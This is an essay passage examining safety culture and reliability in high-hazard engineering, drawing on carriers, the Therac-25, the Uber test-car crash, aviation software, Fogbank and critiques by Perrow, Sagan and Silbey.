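Some researchers have looked for the same habits in high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than their complexity would suggest. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began observing three of them: the FAA's air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric, an electricity company that ran a nuclear power station.

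Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). A carrier is formally a strict hierarchy, but when flying was at its busiest, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. People also watched each other's work and talked constantly, so they were likely to notice each other's mistakes.

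Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in such organisations worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise over rank. In a story often told in this literature, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land while they searched, and the next day the sailor's superiors formally commended him. A software company would do something similar if it thanked a tester for admitting that he might have misread last month's results, and stopped a release because of it.

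The carriers also offer some evidence that these habits can outlast the people who practise them. Sailors left within a few years, yet the ships kept operating safely. This doesn't fully separate culture from experience, because the Navy also had long-serving petty officers, constant training and detailed written procedures to pass on what earlier crews had learned.

Very little of this research concerned software. The controllers and power station staff used computers, but the researchers studied people operating hazardous systems, not writing programs. A mistake on a flight deck may show within seconds, in front of the person who made it, whereas a missing software requirement can stay hidden for years and then cause trouble at another company. If deck crews stay alert because the danger is immediate, software developers may find the same habits much harder to maintain.

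The researchers also chose these organisations because of their good records. They didn't observe similar organisations with poor records, so they couldn't show which habits made these organisations more reliable, or whether less reliable ones had the same habits.

### Complaints about the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software for safety functions that independent circuits and mechanical interlocks had also performed in earlier models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

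The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. When the patient told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that it wasn't possible. The hospital's physicist later asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. The patient sued in November 1985. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had not heard of the incident until March 1986, although the physicist had asked "some rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL administrators must have known by November.

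In July 1985 a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, kept stopping and displaying "no dose". The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard practice because the machines malfunctioned so often. The patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a switch and modified the machines. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, even though it admitted to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. Its warning letter to American hospitals did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

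Canadian regulators asked AECL to make certain malfunctions stop the treatment completely, so that operators could not continue it. AECL instead cut the number of times operators could continue after a malfunction from five to three. It also left out an independent check on the turntable's position, which the regulators and the Hamilton clinic had requested.

In January 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with strange striped burns. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burns, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff believed this, partly because of the claimed improvement in safety.

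In March a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during treatment. AECL's engineers reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and the hospital's physicist remembered them saying that they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient. That patient died within three weeks, and the first died that summer.

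The physicist Fritz Hager and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault. It appeared when the operator corrected a mistake on the screen very quickly, as a practised typist would. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him how fast to type.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever new students made unusual edits on the console, sometimes three times a week, but independent circuits kept the beam off. These repeated near-misses seemed to be only a nuisance until the physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents and made the connection.

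Before the first Tyler accident, staff at three hospitals had already contacted AECL about possible overdoses. If the company had compared their reports and told its other customers, both men in Tyler might have lived. Its handling of complaints therefore added to the harm done by the bug.

It is less certain whether culture was the reason. FDA investigators pointed to a missing procedure, since AECL had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents. Its staff may also have feared lawsuits or sincerely believed that an overdose was impossible. The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL managed the software. Historians have to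 infer the company's values mostly from its letters and testimony in lawsuits.

A written standard might have prevented much of this anyway. One programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation and apparently little testing of the software by itself. No company could work that way and pass DO-178B. Leveson and Turner call the accidents unusual because they involved coding errors, so the case is better evidence about how a company responds to warnings than about how requirements go wrong. And because the account starts from the overdoses, we can't tell from it how many other manufacturers dismissed complaints in the same way about machines that happened to be safe.

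### The Uber test vehicle

On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" in turn, and ignored her previous positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. The engineers had programmed it to wait a second in case of a false alarm, then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. They were relying on the operator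 to take over, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact.

The missing crosswalk condition was a requirements error, and people at Uber had the knowledge to correct it. The company trained its operators with dummies that simulated jaywalkers, operators met real ones on the road, and the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber revised the software to account for jaywalking, among other changes. In a simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This fits the account of how culture affects code better than anything known about the Therac-25. However, there is no evidence of whether an operator or engineer had raised the problem before the crash, or of what happened if they did.

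The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's inattention. It also found that Uber had contributed by failing to adequately assess risk, supervise its operators and address their tendency to trust the automation too much. It called these three failures "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

The investigators largely meant by this that people, plans and checks were missing. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience of safety management. Supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras facing the operators, although such video had helped the company catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year. About five months before the crash, the group had cut the number of operators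 in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Some of these decisions are good evidence of the company's priorities. For example, removing the second operator allowed the company to do more testing but eliminated a safeguard. Other items on the list are weaker evidence of shared values, since a young company may lack a safety plan only because nobody there has ever written one. The NTSB uses a version of the ACSNI definition, which includes competencies, so it can count inexperience as bad culture.

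The NTSB's reasoning is also partly circular. Uber enforced its drug-testing policy only sporadically, and the NTSB treats this as a sign of inadequate culture, although it ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash. It infers a bad culture from unenforced policies and missing checks, then uses that culture to explain other missing checks. To avoid this, the investigators would have needed evidence of the culture that did not depend on these failures, such as what engineers believed would happen to them if they asked to postpone a test.

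The NTSB also looked closely at only one developer, the one whose car had killed someone. At the time of its report, 62 developers had permits to test automated vehicles in California, and only 16 companies had sent the federal regulator a voluntary report on their approach to safety. Other developers may also have had no safety manager and only one operator in each car, but avoided a fatal crash by luck. Researchers could have tested whether the companies with the weakest safety cultures had more accidents by examining all 62 before any of them had a fatal crash, then following their records for several years.

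## The case for long experience and slow change

Uber's test group may have lacked experience as much as safety culture. It was a young organisation with a new kind of product, and there was no earlier generation of self-driving cars from which to learn what tends to go wrong. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, thinks such learning is the main reason airliners so rarely crash. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argued that engineers' tests and models should not be able to deliver the near-perfect reliability that airliners appear to have, and that the practices that do deliver it are hard to copy in other dangerous technologies.

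Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, gives a shorter version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. Tests and calculations cannot establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. They simplify the world, and the events that matter at such rates are so obscure that nobody may have thought of including them.
2. Airliners achieve such rates anyway.
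3. Something other than tests and calculations must therefore supply the last part of their reliability.
4. That something is experience, which the industry gained by keeping its designs similar for decades, investigating failures thoroughly, and delaying or giving up attractive innovations.

Downer thinks tests have some value. A system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours has to cope with events that happen about that often, and engineers can discover most of these in advance. Each tenfold increase in the required reliability adds rarer events, until the most likely source of error is the engineers' own understanding of the system.

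### What tests leave out

Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that even a very long test may be the wrong one, a separate problem from the statistical limit that nobody can run a test for long enough. To show that a jet engine can survive hitting a bird, manufacturers run it at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off. That speed is only one setting in one test of one component, and it is disputed. Critics pointed out that airliners may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that 200 knots is the harsher test, because the fan blade then takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle, but the pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this. The worst speed also depends on how the blades of a particular engine bend and break, which is itself in dispute.

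Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which he examines in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off the Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to prevent this. Straps divided its skin into panels 10 inches square, and a crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so one panel would flap open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing dropped two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as it expected an aircraft to go through in service, and found no major cracks.

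The test fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent those years in warm, salty air, and the sheets of its skin had not bonded well. Salt water seeped between them, corroded the metal and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had known about such cracks but believed none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections.

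Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning that it came from a belief that was well founded but false. Not everyone agrees that it was unforeseeable. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme, though the airline protested that it had complied with the FAA's rules, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had badly bonded skins. The sociologist Barry Turner found in the 1970s that disasters generally follow unheeded warnings. Downer answers that the cracks looked like warnings only once engineers knew what they meant. If Turner is right about most accidents, a company can prevent them by listening better, as safety culture recommends. But even an alert inspector will let the aircraft fly if they share the industry's false belief about cracks.

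### Whether airliners are that reliable

Downer says the accident record implies that critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. This depends on how one counts. Suppose again that 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, and that technical failures cause two crashes a year (an invented figure). The rate is

2 / (22,000 × 3,000) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or one crash in 33 million hours. The figure passes a billion only if we divide it among the 100 or so ways of failing catastrophically that Rushby's derivation assumed, and nobody has counted those. It also leaves out every failure that pilots or backup systems contained.

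The causes are uncertain too. Downer cites US government auditors, who counted 163 major accidents between 1982 and 1991. Of the 120 with a known cause, 12.5% (15 accidents) came from the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7% from human error. Some of the human-error accidents may have involved controls or displays that misled the crew.

Even so, a manufacturer would have to fly about 100 million hours without a crash caused by technical failure to show by testing that such crashes happen no more than once in 33 million hours. No manufacturer flies anywhere near that many hours before an aircraft enters service, so a weaker version of the second step still holds, which is that airliners are much more reliable than anyone could have demonstrated in advance.

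Tests and analysis may have made the programs reliable even if they could not prove it. A program with no dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, whether or not anyone can prove it has none. Careful design could in principle produce such programs from the start, and their long service record would then only show how good they already were. Aloha is evidence against this for airframes, since Boeing's careful design contained a flaw that was discovered only in service. Downer's third step needs similar evidence for software, and the best available is incidents in which approved programs failed after years of use, such as the Perth upset.

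Backup systems are another possible explanation. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in a hundred million hours, a hundred times as often. In June 1982, for example, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, and the pilots could restart them only after a long glide. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that problems like this make regulators' predictions about backups unreliable. Shared causes are a bigger problem with software, because two computers running the same program have the same faults.

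### How flying hours remove flaws

Experience can do more than measure reliability, because each failure gives engineers a chance to correct its cause. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, British specialists in software reliability, worked out in 1996 how much this could achieve in the worst case. Suppose a design contains *N* hidden flaws, and engineers find and remove each one the first time it causes a failure. A flaw that causes failures at a rate of *r* per hour has a probability of e^(−*rT*) of remaining undiscovered after *T* hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate from then on is

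*r* × e^(−*rT*)

If *r* is large, the flaw has almost certainly shown itself already. If *r* is tiny, the flaw may still be there but will hardly ever matter. The contribution is greatest when *r* = 1/*T*, and then equals 1/(e*T*). Whatever the individual rates are, therefore,

expected failure rate after *T* hours ≤ *N* / (e*T*) ≈ 0.37 *N*/*T*

A program with ten flaws that has flown for 10⁷ hours would fail at most about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Suppose the manufacturer then updates it and introduces one new flaw. After a year, in which a fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 3 × 10⁵ hours, the new flaw alone could still cause up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, over three times the limit for the ten old flaws together.

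In the worst case, reducing the failure rate from ten flaws to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3.7 × 10⁹ hours, or 56 years of flying by all 22,000 jets. No single aircraft type can accumulate that many hours, so it has to reuse a design from earlier types. Designs need to stay stable because hours flown on an earlier aircraft count towards the next one only for the parts that stay the same.

The model also assumes that investigators understand every failure immediately and that their corrections add no new flaws. In early 1954 a de Havilland Comet broke up and fell into the sea, and investigators could not determine the cause from the wreckage they recovered. A second Comet crashed four months later from the same cause, metal fatigue that began at the corners of its square windows. Downer suggests that if the Aloha aircraft had disappeared over the ocean, other 737s would surely have failed in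 the same way.

Rushby reports that some countries have begun to treat accidents as crimes, which threatens such investigations because it gives the people who know what happened a reason to keep quiet.

### Evidence that organisations learn from failure

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested whether organisations learn more from failure than from success. They used data on the more than 4,000 orbital rocket launches made worldwide from 1957 to 2004 to estimate how an organisation's chance of failure on its next launch depended on its earlier successes and failures. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they had learned from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on how serious the failure was and how much experience they already had.

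This supports Downer's emphasis on investigating failures, with some reservations. After a run of failures, an organisation may improve partly because its luck returns to normal, or because its government gives it more money. Rockets also fail every few dozen launches, whereas an airliner manufacturer may go years without a crash to learn from.

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied the accidents and incidents of American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents than those whose mishaps had similar causes. They suggested that varied causes make people search more deeply instead of settling for an easy answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit was mostly confined to specialised airlines, while airlines with more varied operations learned more from the experience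 of others.

If that explanation is correct, hours in service are not enough by themselves, because two airlines can have the same number of mishaps and learn different amounts from them. But both studies cover organisations that operate rockets or aircraft, and neither measures whether a company that produces flight software gets better at writing it after a failure.

### Restraint in innovation

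Rushby's account of the industry agrees with Downer's on the pace of change. He says innovations arrive in fairly distinct generations of aircraft, 10 or 20 years apart. A ten-year-old standard therefore still describes roughly the right kind of aircraft, and committees can keep up even though they work slowly. They revised DO-178 only three times between 1982 and 2012, and the last revision took almost seven years.

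The Comet shows the risk of changing a design quickly. Cosgrove's *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* describes it as the first jetliner in commercial service and a great advance, but with technical problems that led to several catastrophic accidents.

But the industry kept using jet engines. Fielding, in *What can go wrong*, a chapter of an aircraft design textbook, agrees that designers naturally trust configurations that have worked before, but gives the jet engine as one of many revolutionary exceptions. Flying became much safer over a period that included such revolutions. Downer notes in his *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles. At that rate there would now be more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Learning from failure may explain much of the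 improvement, but so may radar, better weather forecasts and engines with fewer moving parts.

New uses of software have also made flying safer. Pilots used to fly aircraft into the ground while fully in control of them, usually because they had lost track of where they were. Rushby says such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, have largely ended these crashes. He calls these systems the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety and says they are possible only with software. A manufacturer that waited for decades of service experience before installing them would have made its passengers less safe.

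The warning system is an addition, however, so the pilots can still fly the aircraft as before if it fails silently. If a new kind of fuselage breaks, they have no older one to fall back on. Restraint probably matters most for parts on which everything else depends, and least for those that add a layer of protection.

### Whether the argument holds for software

Downer developed his argument mostly from airframes and engines. Software differs from both in ways that help and hurt it.

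One advantage of software is that it does not corrode. If investigators know the exact inputs and the state of the computer, they can usually reproduce a failure, and once they have corrected the program, every aircraft can have an identical copy. Cracks in metal differ from one aircraft to another, so after the Aloha Airlines accident, airlines had to inspect each old 737.

On the other hand, a small change to a program can have large effects. An engineer can expect a panel made one per cent thicker to behave much as before, but changing one character in a program can reverse a decision about which computer controls the fuel. It is therefore harder to call a new version of a program "similar" to one with a long record.

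Software also grows quickly, and Rushby notes that it has historically doubled in size every two years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 32 over a 10-year generation of aircraft and by about 1,000 over a 20-year one. He argues that if the number of faults per line stays the same, failures of every severity should multiply too. Crashes have not increased on that scale. Perhaps most of the added code does nothing critical, developers now make fewer mistakes per line, or other safeguards catch the failures. None of these explanations depends on the software changing slowly.

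Experience of what the software has to do may stay useful longer. Rushby observes that the parts of DO-178B about requirements have kept their value, while developments in software engineering have overtaken the parts about programming and testing. An autopilot still has to hold an altitude, and a fuel system still has to feed the engines when a pump fails. Nearly all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements, so old lessons would be most useful there. An engineer who knows the previous aircraft's fuel system can ask the right questions about the next one, even if she has never used the programming language.

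That advantage is shrinking as well. Older aircraft had separate computers for functions such as the autopilot and flight management. These computers exchanged messages, but a fault in one could not stop another from calculating. On newer aircraft, many functions share computers and a network, so even a familiar function may be exposed to new hazards.

Downer's own evidence suggests that experience was most limited in computing. *Watching the Watchmaker* cites an internal FAA review from 1989, which found that the agency's staff did not know the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to judge the tests. Branches dealing with advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while those dealing with less innovative fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees for each FAA certification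 employee rose from about 3 to 11. An engineer told Downer that avionics were probably the least reliable part of a large jet and that their failures seemed random.

A fair test of design stability in software would compare functions carried over from earlier aircraft with new ones written by the same company at the same assurance level. If experience matters most, the old functions should have far fewer serious defects per flight hour, even after allowing for their size. Manufacturers could run this test with their own records.

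### Knowledge that is not in the documents

If experience makes software safe, engineers must carry it from one project to the next, and the documents that DO-178B requires may not contain all of it. Designees at manufacturers usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, according to Downer, and the FAA relies on them for judgements that its own staff cannot make.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, examined engineering knowledge in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Most design is what he called normal design, in which engineers know from the start how the device works and roughly how its parts fit together. Much of their knowledge has accumulated through use rather than coming from science.

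In one of his cases, pilots after the First World War could feel whether an aircraft was pleasant and safe to handle, but engineers did not know how to design for that feeling. Engineers and test pilots took about 25 years to turn it into specifications, such as how hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick for each additional *g* of acceleration. In another, American factories of the 1930s learned to fit rivets flush with the aircraft's skin so that air would flow smoothly over it. Each company worked out much of this for itself, and part of it remained the workers' manual skill.

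People can write down some tacit knowledge if they work at it for long enough. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, describes the part that they don't write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who used elaborate computer programs but needed judgement to decide when to believe the results. The designers had acquired that judgement by predicting how a weapon would behave, exploding it and seeing how wrong they had been, and they passed it on by working alongside newcomers.

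MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the knowledge could die out with those who had it. A later generation would then have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them from documents. As evidence, they cited the Soviet Union, which had a description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries still needed years of work before their first tests, in 1949 and 1952 respectively. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both also had to obtain uranium and build reactors. People reinventing the bomb would also start with the knowledge that it is possible and with much better computers.

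The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but this has only partly tested the prediction, because its laboratories have kept designers at work on simulations and ageing warheads. Preserving the designers' knowledge is still a concern, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devotes an issue of its magazine to how it keeps, protects and passes on knowledge.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost technical knowledge involves Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set out to refurbish the W76 in the early 2000s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with expertise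 in production had retired or left (quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*).

Engineers had to work out the process again. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that they had a tentative method in March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. In September the agency made the work an urgent priority, and spent another $69 million before it had a working method. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA dated successful production to spring 2008.

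MSDN Magazine (2016), a Microsoft publication for programmers, warns about software projects with the story of engineers who could not see for months why their material performed badly. The magazine traces the problem to modern cleaning processes, which had removed a necessary impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers apparently never knew that the impurity mattered.

Neither better records nor a retired expert would have mentioned the impurity if nobody knew it was important. This complicates both the usual interpretations, although GAO's complaint about missing records does support sceptics who say that much tacit knowledge is merely undocumented. The old factory had made Fogbank correctly by doing what it had always done. An organisation in that position is safest if it changes as little as possible, because it cannot tell which of its habits are essential. The same could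 be true of a company that runs an old flight control program on a new processor, if the program had always depended on a delay in the old processor that nobody had noticed.

Engineers recovered the process for making Fogbank within a few years, without the original workforce and with few records. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to put some emphasis on restarting production, which makes the recovery sound easier than it was. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons and objects that officials used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new warheads.

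The delay also had causes other than Fogbank. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. According to the Arms Control Association, GAO found that the causes included an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the missing knowledge.

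The engineers knew that they had failed, because the new material did not pass their tests. A software team that has lost an old lesson about fuel pumps may get no such signal. Its program will pass every test the team thinks to write, and the omission may be discovered only in flight.

### Who decides to change slowly

Downer thinks experience accumulates only if a company pays for investigations, accepts findings that it was at fault, and turns down new materials and technologies that promise an advantage over its competitors. He argues that no regulator can fully enforce these practices. The rules may require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but they cannot define exactly what a light modification is. A great deal of money depends on how a change is classified, so he thinks the culture of the people who decide is extremely important.

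Here, culture leads senior managers to protect a way of working whose benefits may not appear for decades and which they cannot justify with numbers, whereas at the imaginary fuel computer supplier it led engineers to report a doubt before delivery. A company might be good at only one of these.

Managers may also avoid radical designs for commercial reasons. A new type is expensive to develop and approve, and airlines like aircraft that their pilots and mechanics already know. If those reasons are enough to keep designs stable, a safety culture is not needed to do so. The two motives would lead to different decisions when a profitable change meant discarding part of what experience had taught. A company that had been cautious only for profit would make the change, and might describe it to the regulator as a minor modification.

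## The objection that safety culture is named only after accidents

A company that is cautious out of conviction can look the same for decades as one that is cautious for profit. Outsiders usually ask which kind a company was only after a disaster, and sceptics think the answer is of little use by then.

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers suggested that countries differ in their "safety culture". *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a review of how people talk about safety and culture, recounts that a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a similar accident eight months later. The US workplace safety regulator had earlier declared that plant to be in good order. After the accident, it called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and cited hundreds of longstanding,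 wilful violations.

The first inspectors may have been careless, or the second may have been looking for someone to blame. Either way, their assessments differed far more than the plant had changed between inspections.

### Knowing how it ended

People judge events differently once they know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people thought the ending had been more likely than the others did, and they believed they would have foreseen it. Accident investigators always know the outcome too. If a sensor brings down an aircraft, an engineer's earlier unanswered email about it looks like a warning, even though the same email would have seemed routine without the accident.

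Investigating only companies that have had accidents adds to the problem. Suppose 100 companies write the same kind of software, and 70 of them have habits that an investigator would call a weak safety culture, such as rushed reviews and ignored complaints. Suppose also that culture makes no difference, and ten of the 100 companies have accidents at random. Investigators will then find a weak culture at about seven of the ten and blame it, but nobody will investigate the other 63 companies with the same habits. Testing whether culture matters requires comparing the accident rates of the two groups, which here are both 10% (7 out of 70 and 3 out of 30). Accident reports don't include the totals of 70 and 30 needed to calculate those rates.

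European air traffic control paid little attention to safety culture until a runway collision at Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The paper calls culture the "driving force" of aviation safety. It also attributes Europe's good record to better technology, maintenance, safety management and teamwork, and gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

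None of this proves that culture is irrelevant. If weak cultures did cause accidents, investigators would find evidence of them afterwards. The objection is that investigators would write much the same reports even if culture were not a cause.

### Accidents that need no bad culture

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents without blaming anyone's attitudes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot observe directly. The systems are also "tightly coupled", meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a small failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

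He developed the idea from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. An investigator who knows the valve was stuck can easily list the clues they missed, but at the time those clues fitted several explanations. The light resembles a requirements error, because it worked as designed but was designed to show the signal instead of the valve's position.

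Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often a given system will fail. It is consistent with a reactor that melts down once in ten years and with one that melts down once in 10,000, and culture could explain the difference. Airliners are also a problem for the theory, since they are complex, tightly coupled and very safe. Perrow attributed their safety partly to people's interests, since crashes are public, pilots share the danger and have unions, and influential people fly. Interests could also explain the record of flight software without shared values, because a supplier has good reason to be careful when a mistake would make the news and its customer would sue.

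Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's ideas against research on high-reliability organisations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, so the forces in charge of them seemed highly reliable. Sagan used freedom of information requests to get access to their archives. As Silbey recounts, he found repeated near-misses, with people breaking safety rules at moments of high alert, including the Cuban missile crisis.

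In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The aircraft was in the air only because the United States kept armed bombers flying as a backup to its missiles, so a safeguard against one danger had created another. Sagan also found that officers learned little from such events because rival branches of the military hid information from each other and people feared publicity.

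Silbey concludes from this that only chance prevented a nuclear explosion. That goes a little far, because the bombs' designers had taken care that an accidental blast would not set off a nuclear one. But Sagan's archives show that an organisation can have a spotless record for decades without the openness and learning that are supposed to produce one. A researcher who had inferred its culture from its record would have been wrong, and inferring the culture of avionics companies from the absence of software-caused crashes relies on the same reasoning.

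### Power and money

Silbey's own complaint is that talk of culture hides who makes decisions and who bears the consequences. In her account, insurers, unions, courts and regulators each had their own reasons to prevent accidents from the late nineteenth century on. American insurers, for instance, set up the first fire departments and a laboratory to test electrical appliances, because fires cost them money. From the 1980s on, governments weakened much of this system, and the phrase "safety culture" spread over the same period. Silbey found no references to it before 1980, 570 in the 1990s, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. She suggests that the phrase appeals to people who would rather make individuals responsible for safety than regulate companies.

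The timing is weak evidence that deregulation caused the talk of safety culture. The phrase was already in use after Bhopal, but it entered the professional literature through the 1986 report on Chernobyl. That accident happened at a state-owned plant in the Soviet Union and had nothing to do with deregulated markets. Silbey herself claims only that the two trends have an affinity, not that one caused the other.

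Her case study of BP is more convincing. In March 2005 an explosion at the company's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named tired workers as one of the root causes. An independent panel pointed out that workers were just as tired at refineries that had not blown up. It attributed the fatigue to managers' reliance on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, but it held the company's board responsible. Its report is therefore evidence both for and against Silbey, since people can also use the word "culture" to criticise the powerful.

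Norwegian rules require oil companies to have a sound culture of health, safety and environment. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, studied how the regulator and the companies used the term "culture" with each other. They warn that once a report has named culture as the cause, people may stop looking for other causes. If investigators of a software failure conclude that the supplier "lacked a safety culture", they may never ask who agreed to a delivery date that left no time for review.

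Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov (2017), in *Regulating the Intangible*, reply that the requirement did some good. A regulator cannot enforce it like a rule about valves, but they think it helped both sides discuss informal parts of safety that had been hard to raise. Their reply carries some weight because Antonsen is also one of the best-known critics of attempts to measure safety culture.

Sceptics and defenders of safety culture sometimes agree on what happened but name the cause differently. If directors cut testing time to please investors, a sceptic blames money and a defender blames values. The defender would then train managers and encourage people to report problems, while the sceptic would give regulators, unions or courts more power over the directors.

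### Two surveys that came before an accident

Researchers can avoid hindsight by measuring culture before anything goes wrong. In 2003 the staff of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, answered a questionnaire about safety culture, and the results were favourable. In November 2004 the crew lost control of a well, and gas came up through the seabed beneath the platform. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout and found that the investigations described a very different organisation from the one in the survey.

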